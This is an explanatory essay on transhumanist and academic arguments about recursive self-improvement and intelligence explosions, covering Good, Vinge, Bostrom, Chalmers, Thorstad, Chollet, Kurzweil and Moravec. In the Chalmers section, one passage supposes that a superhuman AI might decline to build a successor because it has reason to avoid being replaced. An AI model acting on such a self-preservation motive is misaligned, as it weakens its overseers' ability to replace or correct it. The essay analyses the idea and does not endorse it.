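# Transhumanist views of machine-driven innovation and recursive self-improvement

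## What it means for machines to take over innovation

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond biological limits such as ageing, disease and the capacity of the human brain. Many transhumanists also expect intelligent machines to take over most research from people at some point. These machines would invent better machines, among other things, and progress would then be far faster than human researchers could achieve. The idea is older than the organised transhumanist movement, and economists, AI companies and policy institutes now discuss it for their own reasons.

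### Why the pace of technology matters to transhumanists

The anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, traces the movement's name to a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley and the movement itself to California in the 1980s. The philosopher Max More, one of its founders there, made acceleration part of its definition. In his 1990 wording, which he repeats in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, transhumanists seek "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its human form through science and technology.

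The *Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote with contributions from others for the World Transhumanist Association, later defined transhumanism as a movement that affirms the possibility and desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition, above all through technologies that eliminate ageing and enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. Whether such improvement is desirable is a matter of values, but the claim that it is possible is a forecast that depends on inventions nobody has yet made. Transhumanists still use education and culture to improve people, as humanists always have, but Bostrom insists that becoming posthuman (a being whose basic capacities radically exceed those of present humans) would take radical changes to brains and bodies, not just a different way of thinking about oneself.

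The pace of invention determines who benefits. Cryonics, the practice of storing a body at very low temperature after death, is the plainest example. Bostrom (2005) explains in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that supporters of cryonics hope later medicine will repair both the freezing damage and whatever killed the patient. In effect, they are betting that research will continue for as long as that takes. Bostrom (2009) gives a more general reason for the interest in invention, which is that most of the important differences between people today and their distant ancestors ultimately come from technology.

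A machine that could invent would be more useful to transhumanists than any single invention, because it could produce the others. The FAQ discusses molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing to atomic precision), uploading (the transfer of a human mind to a computer) and superintelligence, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence could quickly develop further technologies. Farman reports that scholars sometimes divide the movement into a "carbon-based" strand, focused on enhancing human bodies, and a "silicon-based" strand, focused on machine minds. Inventive machines matter to both strands, since a person who wants a cure for ageing may see them as the quickest way to get one, while some on the silicon side see the growth of machine intelligence as itself the next stage of history.

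### The main terms

Autonomous innovation is technological progress in which machines choose, produce and test the next improvements with little or no human direction. A program that proposes ten thousand molecules for chemists to sort through meets only part of this definition, because the chemists still choose and test. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI forecasting, described the extreme case, which he called PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement": one AI system, or a collection of them, that can do everything people now do to speed up science and technology. Cunningham (2026) includes the term in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which compares definitions from nearly thirty publications and finds that most of the terms were never used again after they were coined.

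Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn are better at building their successors. The word "self" can mislead, because recent writers usually mean a lineage in which one system helps design the next. By contrast, the "seed AI" that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about in 2007 was a program designed to understand and modify itself. Recent writers also disagree about how much AI must contribute for the process to count as RSI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, separates a "prosaic" version, a compounding rise in the productivity of AI laboratories, from a "maximalist" one, in which a system can design its successor unaided. Both quotations are in Cunningham's collection, as is a 2026 essay in which Marina Favaro and Clark reserve the term for the maximalist version and say that AI has not reached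 it. On the broad definition, a laboratory already has a weak form of RSI if its engineers work faster because of the model they built last year.

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven progress is too fast or too strange for people to foresee. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, and made superhuman intelligence the essence of the idea. Bostrom points out in the FAQ that a change could be abrupt without being unpredictable, so anyone who claims both needs a separate argument for each. Economists have tried to quantify the idea. William Nordhaus put the threshold at economic growth of 20 per cent a year, and Robin Hanson imagined a world economy that takes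 between a week and a month to double, compared with about fifteen years in 2008.

The statistician I. J. Good called a runaway growth of machine intelligence an "intelligence explosion." He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Good (1962) had already described educating a machine, teaching it how it is built, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. In that earlier version he predicted an explosive development in science, which is closer to the transhumanist hope than the later phrase is.

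Many authors treat "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" as synonyms. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, define both as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. Growth theorists can be much stricter. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish a "Type I" explosion, where growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at any given date, from a "Type II" explosion, where output becomes infinite in finite time. Only Type II is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and a forecast of very rapid progress does not require it.

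### Three claims, and a case that separates them

The expectation combines three claims:

- Autonomy: machines can innovate without people.
- Feedback: what the machines invent improves the inventor.
- Acceleration: the resulting loop speeds up.

Three claims are easy to conflate, although each could be true while another is false: machines replace human designers, the systems they design are better designers, and each round of design takes less time. The FAQ's summary of the singularity combines all three in one sentence, in which smarter systems design systems that are smarter still, "and can do so more swiftly than the original human designers".

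Engineers use computers to draw, simulate and check new computer chips. Vinge had already listed computer-aided design in 1993 among the tools that spare people low-level drudgery. The new chips go into computers that run the design software faster, which helps engineers design the next chip. This is a feedback loop, but it isn't autonomous, because people decide what the chip is for, how much power it may draw and when the design is good enough to manufacture.

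The loop speeds up by itself only if the work of designing each chip grows more slowly than the speed of the chips doing that work. Suppose that each generation of chips runs the design software twice as fast as the last. If the computation needed to lay out and check the next chip less than doubles, each round is shorter than the one before. If it doubles, every round takes the same time, and the chips keep improving at a constant pace. If it grows fourfold, each round takes twice as long as the last.

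Acceleration in this sense means that the doubling time itself shrinks. Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles roughly every eighteen months to two years, describes steady exponential growth, in which the absolute gains increase but the doubling time stays constant. A stronger notion, self-sustaining acceleration, requires AI progress to keep speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. A chip industry that can always hire more engineers is a poor test of this because its labour input is not fixed. Vinge described a scenario without a singularity, in which hardware progress levels off in the early 2000s because people cannot automate such complex chip design work.

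Some of these claims can also be true without others. A machine that discovered a better battery with no human help would have innovated autonomously, but the battery would not make it a better inventor. Research can also speed up through better tools while people remain in charge. According to the FAQ, the Human Genome Project finished ahead of schedule largely because early forecasters underestimated how much the instruments would improve.

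Separating feedback, autonomy and acceleration helps in weighing evidence about AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that several leading laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code. That is good evidence of feedback and some evidence of autonomy, but it does not establish acceleration. The paper finds it unclear how much AI is speeding up the research, because no laboratory systematically reports how far improvements in its models trace back to ideas from AI.

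### How much of the work the machine does

How far a machine innovates "without people" depends on which parts of research it takes over. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two kinds of work in AI research. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, keep it running, fix bugs and assemble data. Research scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. So far AI has been most useful for engineering, especially coding. A simple scale runs from a machine that does neither kind of work by itself to one that does both.

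| Level | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Performs an operation on command, as a circuit simulator does | Everything else |
| Assistant | Completes a task that a person specifies, such as writing and debugging a program | Divide the project into tasks and check the results |
| Project runner | Plans and carries out a whole project, experiments included, towards a goal that a person sets | Choose the goal, supply the resources and judge the outcome |
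| Agenda setter | Decides which questions are worth pursuing and how to spend the resources | Oversee the work, if they do anything |

The leading AI systems of late 2026 fall between assistant and project runner. Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Their finding is limited to disclosed systems, and companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them.

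The scale records who does which task, whereas Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, considers what would happen to a field if the people left. In the definitions that Cunningham reproduces, a field reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can just barely keep producing something. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing all the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise productivity. Forecasters who predict "full automation" may mean any of these, and the difference could be large, since a laboratory that can barely run without its staff would still work much better with them.

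Observers also disagree about what the current position on the scale means. Toner and colleagues report that some see the early stages of the loop Good described, while others see a more mundane change, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to spreadsheets. Both views are consistent with the facts about how laboratories use AI today.

### Who developed the idea

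Alan Turing suggested in 1951, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes in a timeline of early ideas, that machines which had begun to think would soon outstrip people. The works that later writers return to most often came afterwards:

- 1965: I. J. Good publishes *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* and names the intelligence explosion.
- 1988: Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicts in *Mind Children* that supercomputers will match human intelligence by 2010 and that self-improving machines will later surpass it.
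- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, ties the singularity to superhuman intelligence and says he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030.
- 2001 and 2005: Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, sets out his "law of accelerating returns" in an essay and then predicts a singularity by mid-century in *The Singularity Is Near*.
- 2007: Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a seed AI built for recursive self-improvement.
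- 2014: Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an early AI could design an improved version of itself, and that repeating this might lead to an intelligence explosion.

Transhumanism and the belief that machines will drive innovation overlap, but a person can hold one without the other. Good published his paper before the transhumanist movement existed. The economists who quantified the singularity were asking about growth rates, and a person can answer that question either way without wanting to live forever or upload a mind. Toner and colleagues brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, who broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible but disagreed widely about how likely it is.

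Not all transhumanists expect AI to bring sudden, dramatic change. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that they "differ widely" in the probability they give to Vinge's scenario. Two years later, in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, he reported that some considered it likely, while others thought that progress in AI would probably never bring such a change. Transhumanism does not depend on this scenario. Bostrom's examples of technologies that already existed or seemed only decades away included genetic engineering, prosthetics, anti-ageing medicine and drugs that improve memory, and human researchers could develop all of these at their own pace.

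## The argument that a machine able to design machines would run away

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up three sentences of his 1965 paper. Later writers added other routes to superhuman intelligence, an equation and a formal proof, but nearly all of them kept his central inference that a machine better than people at designing machines will start a chain of ever better machines. Good did not support one step of that inference, and most of the dispute since then has been about that step.

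### Good's argument, premise by premise

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Most of the paper then discusses how a machine could represent meaning and retrieve information. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and argued as follows:

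1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

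Premise 1 is a forecast. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the rest of the argument does not depend on the date. In 1962 he had given one reason to expect machines to pass the human level once they came near it. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a "baby Newton" for a small percentage more. On this view, an outstanding mind is only slightly harder to engineer than an ordinary one, so there is no particular reason to expect progress to stop between them.

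Premise 2 is hard to deny, and premise 3 seems to follow from the definition. But Good compared the machine with any one person, whereas the first ultraintelligent machine would presumably be built by a large community of researchers with many tools and decades of earlier work. A machine could be a better designer than each of those people individually and still be worse than all of them together. Running many copies of the machine might close the gap, but this further assumes that the copies would be affordable and would work together well enough.

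The step from 3 to 4 is weak because "could design even better machines" describes a single generation, and an explosion takes many. The second machine has to be better than the first at designing machines, not merely at chess or chemistry. The gains must not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next, and the work must not take longer each time. Good offered no argument that these conditions would hold.

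### What Vinge added

Vinge made the conclusion less dependent on a single invention. He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, becomes a superhuman intelligence.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
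- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

The second and third routes combine people with computers, and the fourth does not need a thinking machine. Vinge called combining people and computers "intelligence amplification" and suspected it was much easier than pure AI, because humans had already evolved solutions to the hardest problems. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

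Vinge also gave a reason why progress would speed up. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection works, because they have to try things out in the world. People can imagine the consequences first, which Vinge thought made them thousands of times faster at many problems. He argued that entities running such mental simulations at much higher speed would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals. But he doubted that speed was enough. He called a fast human-level mind "weakly" superhuman, and asked whether a dog's mind would reach any human insight if it ran for a thousand years.

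Vinge based his dates, 2005 to 2030, largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. As of late 2026, a few years of that window remain. He describes a 1992 workshop whose participants disagreed widely about how far the hardware had to go. Most thought it would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than commonly believed, which could have left the machines short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge accepted that if this second group was right, the singularity might never come.

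Vinge wrote that beyond the singularity "our models must be discarded". Everything people know about how societies and technologies develop comes from a world in which humans were the cleverest agents, so it offers little guidance once they are not. As evidence, he cited science-fiction writers, who found that their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not imagine. Some forecasts are still possible without knowing the details, just as a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win a game of chess without predicting a single move. Discarding all models is also a problem for Vinge's own case, because it leaves none to show that the acceleration continues past that point.

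### Seed AI and the returns on thinking

In *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), Yudkowsky proposed starting with a self-modifying seed AI. It would only have to be good enough at improving itself to get started, whereas Good's machine has to surpass people at everything. The philosopher David Chalmers agrees that this is possible in principle. But he writes in *The Singularity* (2010) that humans are still the clearest case of a system with the capacity to amplify intelligence, and that it is not obvious that anything less intelligent could do it.

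Self-improvement does not guarantee a runaway. An optimising compiler, for example, translates programs into a form that runs faster. An engineer can run it on its own code to get a faster compiler, but repeating the process with the new compiler produces essentially the same program again, because the new compiler uses the same optimisation methods. To run away, a seed AI would have to keep discovering new methods.

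Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asked about "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment". A mind uses some of its thinking to improve itself, which lets it think more or better, and it uses some of that gain to make the next improvement. The outcome depends on how much further improvement each one makes possible. If one unit of improvement leads to half a unit more, which leads to a quarter, and so on, the total approaches two units and the process dies out. If each unit leads to more than one further unit, the process grows until something else stops it.

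Part of Yudkowsky's evidence came from human evolution, in which natural selection kept favouring larger brains and eventually produced a species that builds computers. He took this as a sign that the returns on better brains do not diminish sharply. He also discussed a bias in this evidence, since only a lineage in which intelligence was an advantage could have produced anyone to study the question. The paper also covers whether an explosion would happen inside one system or spread across many, the main subject of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky ended by calling the whole matter an open problem, a less confident position than Good's "unquestionably".

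### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom put the same question as a fraction in *Superintelligence* (2014). One quantity is optimisation power, the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of the effort. The other is recalcitrance, the amount of optimisation power it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives the relation as:

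Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

A team that applies 100 units of effort a year against a recalcitrance of 20 therefore gains five units of intelligence a year. The formula is close to a definition, and it can't be used to forecast anything without assumptions about how the two quantities will change. Optimisation power should rise once the system helps design itself, but recalcitrance could rise or fall.

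Bostrom's best-known illustration assumes that recalcitrance falls, halving whenever the system's intelligence doubles. It also assumes that human developers alone would double that intelligence every 18 months, and that the system's own contribution begins equal to theirs and grows with its intelligence. Thorstad reports that, under these assumptions, intelligence doubles within 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9, and becomes infinite at 18. The first row of the table below uses these assumptions. The other two rows use the same equation and starting speed, and change only what happens to recalcitrance.

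| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Months to first doubling | Months to second | Months to third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 7.5 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Stays the same | 10.5 | 13.3 | 15.3 |
| Doubles | 15.4 | 38.7 | 88.6 |

In the middle row, the doubling time rises gradually towards 18 months as the developers' fixed contribution matters less, then stays there, giving steady exponential growth. In the bottom row, the system still improves itself without end, but each doubling takes more than twice as long as the one before. All three systems design their own successors, so that fact alone is not enough to determine which row describes the real world. Growth theorists have since worked out more exact conditions for acceleration.

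According to an online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom argued that recalcitrance would fall by appealing to past rates of improvement in hardware and software, which he took to mean that the intelligence of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months. He also described sources of easy gains. If the first human-level AI were an emulation of a human brain, for example, engineers could quickly simplify it and copy other people's brains. An AI trained on a small collection of text could move on to the Library of Congress. Thorstad finds both scenarios plausible but thinks such gains would soon run out, and notes that Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns from emulation.

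### Chalmers's version

Chalmers tried to turn Good's reasoning into a valid argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

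- Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows a much longer timescale than Bostrom's 18 months. Each premise is also conditional on there being no "defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to.

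For equivalence, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so deliberate designers should be able to do it faster. Extension requires people to build the first AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Neither is brain emulation, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training. Companies build today's leading systems with machine learning, which fits Chalmers's argument, although it is not yet clear how far they can extend the method.

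The amplification premise contains the disputed step in Good's argument. Chalmers supports it with his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and each system creates a successor, intelligence eventually exceeds any given level. Chalmers suggests a hundredfold increase as a possible threshold for superintelligence. With a gain of 10 per cent in each generation, reaching that threshold would take 49 generations.

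The outcome is very sensitive to the thesis. Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns is a gain of 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, as Good said it could, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. If the gains instead shrink more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of the original 10 per cent, and so on, there is no ceiling, but intelligence takes about 60 billion billion generations to reach a hundred times its starting value.

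Chalmers describes a separate "speed explosion", in which faster computers speed up the design of still faster ones. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1985, and Yudkowsky stated it concisely in 1996. If computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own time, and the designers run on the computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and speed would become infinite after four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, but Chalmers thinks that a large gain in speed with a limited gain in intelligence would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Greater speed would not remove a ceiling on intelligence, however, so in the series that stops at 21 per cent, faster designers would reach the same limit sooner.

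Chalmers sorts the remaining obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles include diminishing returns, an upper limit to intelligence, and the possibility that humans fall just short of being able to build something cleverer than themselves. He doubts the last two, because evolution is unlikely to have stopped by chance right next to a limit. Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that improves itself is too narrow. Machines might become ever better at programming, for example, without becoming better at science or at making peace. Manifestation obstacles arise when a system could create a better successor but does not, because it lacks resources or someone prevents it.

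He thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation. People might decide against building AI+, and an AI+ might conclude that a more intelligent successor would not be in its interests. Vinge had dismissed this possibility in 1993, arguing that every advance in automation gives such a competitive advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. That may be true of rival companies and states, but it is less convincing for a machine that has no rivals and has good reason to avoid being replaced.

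### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude above the human average. He argues that such growth is so unusual that its defenders need very strong evidence for it, and that showing it is possible isn't enough.

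His comparison with population growth shows how extrapolation can fail. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 fitted the trend with a curve that became infinite in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Growth can accelerate for decades and then slow down, so a defender of the singularity has to show that rapid growth would last, which is harder than showing that it has begun.

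Thorstad finds no such argument in Chalmers. Chalmers defended proportionality by pointing out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers. Both objections are sound, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little direct support.

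Thorstad then gives reasons to expect a slowdown. The most important is that ideas become harder to find. Drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. One economic review estimated that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same difficulty because it lies in the problems rather than in the people working on them. He adds that a single step that is hard to improve can hold up the rest, and that physical limits already make it hard to shrink transistors further.

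Chips, however, kept improving exponentially throughout those years because companies kept adding money and engineers. In the loop that Good imagined, machines would supply the extra effort. Falling productivity would stop the acceleration only if the difficulty of research grew faster than the supply of machine researchers, and Thorstad's examples do not measure that for AI.

His other main argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

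These results depend on the units used. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. When a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. Chalmers noted in 2010 that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. Both sides would do better to replace "intelligence" with something that has natural units, such as how long a given research project takes.

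*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* answers recent criticism from academic philosophers and concedes part of it. It argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that it is credible that recursive self-improvement could change the capabilities of large AI models enough, and quickly enough, to matter for safety. Thorstad's arguments do less damage to this claim than to the much stronger one he attacks, since diminishing returns are compatible with a burst of rapid progress that later fades.

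### Does intelligence belong to the machine alone?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected to the idea that a mind could keep improving itself by thought alone. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that intelligence is always fitted to particular problems and surroundings. A human brain develops its abilities in a human body and culture, and a child who grows up without other people does not become an able adult. Most of what people call their intelligence, he wrote, is outside their heads, in language, books, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone would be limited by its environment. Science already improves itself in the way Good described, since its discoveries help scientists make more discoveries, but Chollet judged its progress to be roughly linear despite exponentially growing effort.

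Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that people build and improve tools using an enormous collection of existing ones, and that each new tool then joins the collection. No single tool produces its own successor. If that also holds for AI, self-improvement happens in the economy as a whole, of which a single clever machine would be only one part.

Yudkowsky published a reply to Chollet soon afterwards. Chollet had relied partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that most of those problems are patternless noise, whereas the real world is regular enough that a brain that evolved on the savannah can also design rockets. He also held that culture cannot explain everything, because chimpanzees who grow up among people do not learn what human children learn.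 He argued that some difference in the brain lets humans use the culture around them, and that a further difference of that kind might matter just as much.

The reply refutes the claim that general problem-solving is impossible. It is weaker against Chollet's observation about science, which concerns how fast a whole civilisation improves with the best brains it has. Current AI systems complicate the debate for both men because they learn from an immense amount of human writing. This makes them depend on culture, as Chollet said, but it also means that, unlike an isolated child, they start with it.

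### Which premises need numbers

The table shows which steps in the argument follow from definitions and which depend on facts about the world.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| People can build a machine more intelligent than any human | A forecast; no known principle forbids it |
| Designing machines is an intellectual activity | True by the meaning of the words |
| The machine could design better machines than people can | Follows if it outperforms whole research organisations, and not just individuals |
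| Each successor is a better designer by at least a fixed proportion | Needs numbers: the gain in design ability per generation |
| Each generation arrives at least as quickly as the last | Needs numbers: the effort a generation takes, and the speed and quantity of machine researchers |
| The systems actually build their successors | Depends on resources and on the choices of people and machines |

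Good's "explosion" requires both the fourth and fifth steps to hold, at least for enough generations that machines far surpass people. With the fourth step alone, intelligence would grow without limit, but perhaps very slowly, because a generation might take a century. Without the fourth, the improvements could shrink towards nothing even if the fifth held and the generations came ever faster.

That last condition makes the claim easier to defend than its critics sometimes allow, because proportionality does not have to hold for ever. With gains of 10 per cent a generation, it would have to last 49 generations to produce Chalmers's hundredfold increase, and only eight to produce a machine twice as capable as the first.

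## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In Good's account, runaway improvement begins when somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularize the singularity, thinks the acceleration began much earlier, with the first tools or even the first living cells. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that progress keeps speeding up because each round of innovation uses the tools from the round before. If he is right, the growth rates missing from Good's argument can be found in the historical record.

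### Tools that make the next tools

Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, the methods developed at one stage help create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on developing it, which Kurzweil regards as another feedback that makes the growth rate itself increase.

Kurzweil's law does not require any machine to invent alone. He mentions Good's intelligence explosion, but in his account superhuman intelligence arrives late in a process that people have driven for millennia. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than scientists today and working a thousand times faster, and says that one year would be like a millennium. That figure accounts only for their speed, not for the extra intelligence that Good considered decisive.

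Kurzweil's theory is easier to test than Good's because it implies that acceleration should already be visible. Good's theory allows for a long period without visible acceleration before an intelligence explosion.

Kurzweil accepts that any particular technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, rapid growth and then a levelling off. He argues that growth continues through paradigm shifts, in which a new approach takes over as the old one reaches its limits. Computing had passed through five paradigms by 2001: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law, which describes only the last of these, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. But four successful transitions are a short record, and nothing in the mechanism guarantees that a successor will be ready in time; airliners, for example, fly no faster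 today than they did in the 1960s.

### Twenty thousand years in one century

Kurzweil claims that the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. This claim depends on his estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade.

A simple calculation reproduces his figures. It doubles the rate of progress every decade and counts each decade at its final rate, so the first runs at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times. Ten years at each rate add up to 20,460 years of progress. The same method gives 100 years of progress by 2025 (20 + 40 + 40), which matches his remark that a century of progress would take 25 calendar years. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the century's total is lower, about 14,800 years.

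The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the rate of progress doubled every 20 years instead of every ten, the century would bring about 900 years of progress. The ten-year figure therefore needs good evidence, but "progress" has no agreed unit. Kurzweil measures it by the time between paradigm shifts, so his measure depends on which events are counted as paradigm shifts.

Kurzweil estimated that the whole 20th century amounted to about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and a later article, *Reinventing humanity*, lowers this to about 20. If progress had kept accelerating as he predicted, the first quarter of the 21st century should have brought four or five times as much change as the entire 20th, which introduced antibiotics, aircraft, nuclear power and computers. That might be defensible for computing but is hard to defend for technology as a whole.

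### Why the choice of equation decides the result

The essay includes a small mathematical model. V is the computing power that a fixed amount of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

Knowledge therefore grows by a constant percentage each year, which is ordinary exponential growth, like Moore's law.

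To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil adds N, the amount spent on computation, and assumes that it also grows exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = abNW, so the percentage growth rate of knowledge rises in proportion to spending. The solution is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. The essay's simplified formula mistakenly has an exponent that grows with the square of time, which would make the growth rate rise only linearly. All the acceleration in this model comes from the growth of N. If spending stayed fixed, growth would return to a steady exponential, so the model does not describe self-sustaining acceleration.

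Two years earlier, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) had made the bolder assumption that each additional unit of knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = exp(W). When people produce knowledge at a steady pace, this gives Moore's law. When computers produce all of it, dW/dt = V, and therefore dV/dt = V². Each doubling of computing power then takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, and V becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought it most realistic to add the two contributions together. Growth then looks like Moore's law for a long time, until the computers' contribution exceeds the people's and V again becomes infinite.

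Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and he calls this assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. Taken literally, that remark leads to Moravec's equation, which gives an infinite result, although Kurzweil insists that growth rates will stay finite.

Moravec considered V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching through more knowledge takes more computation. But the infinity proved hard to remove. It remained when he assumed only that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, which makes V = W².

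Moravec later found the general rule, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). If x grows at a rate equal to x raised to some power, any power above 1 takes x to infinity at a finite date, and a power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth. The table starts each curve at x = 1, and its first row extends his calculation to a power below 1.

| Rate at which x grows | x at time 1 | x at time 5 | What happens later |
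|---|---|---|---|
| x^0.5 | 2.25 | 12.25 | Percentage growth slows down for ever |
| x | 2.72 | 148 | Steady exponential growth |
| x^1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | Infinite at time 10 |
| x² | Infinite | – | – |
| x(1 + log x) | 5.57 | About 10^64 | Double exponential; never infinite |

At time 1, the steady exponential and the curve that will become infinite differ by about 5 per cent. Nobody can measure the world's knowledge that precisely, so even a perfect fit to past data could not show which curve describes history. In the last row, x reaches an astronomical value without ever becoming infinite, so whether a curve becomes infinite is also a poor test of what matters in practice.

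The programmer Hal Finney raised a more basic doubt in an online discussion, *Re: Hans Moravec*. He thought knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people. These problems would lower the exponent, possibly below 1. Economists have since built models of when research can overcome such losses.

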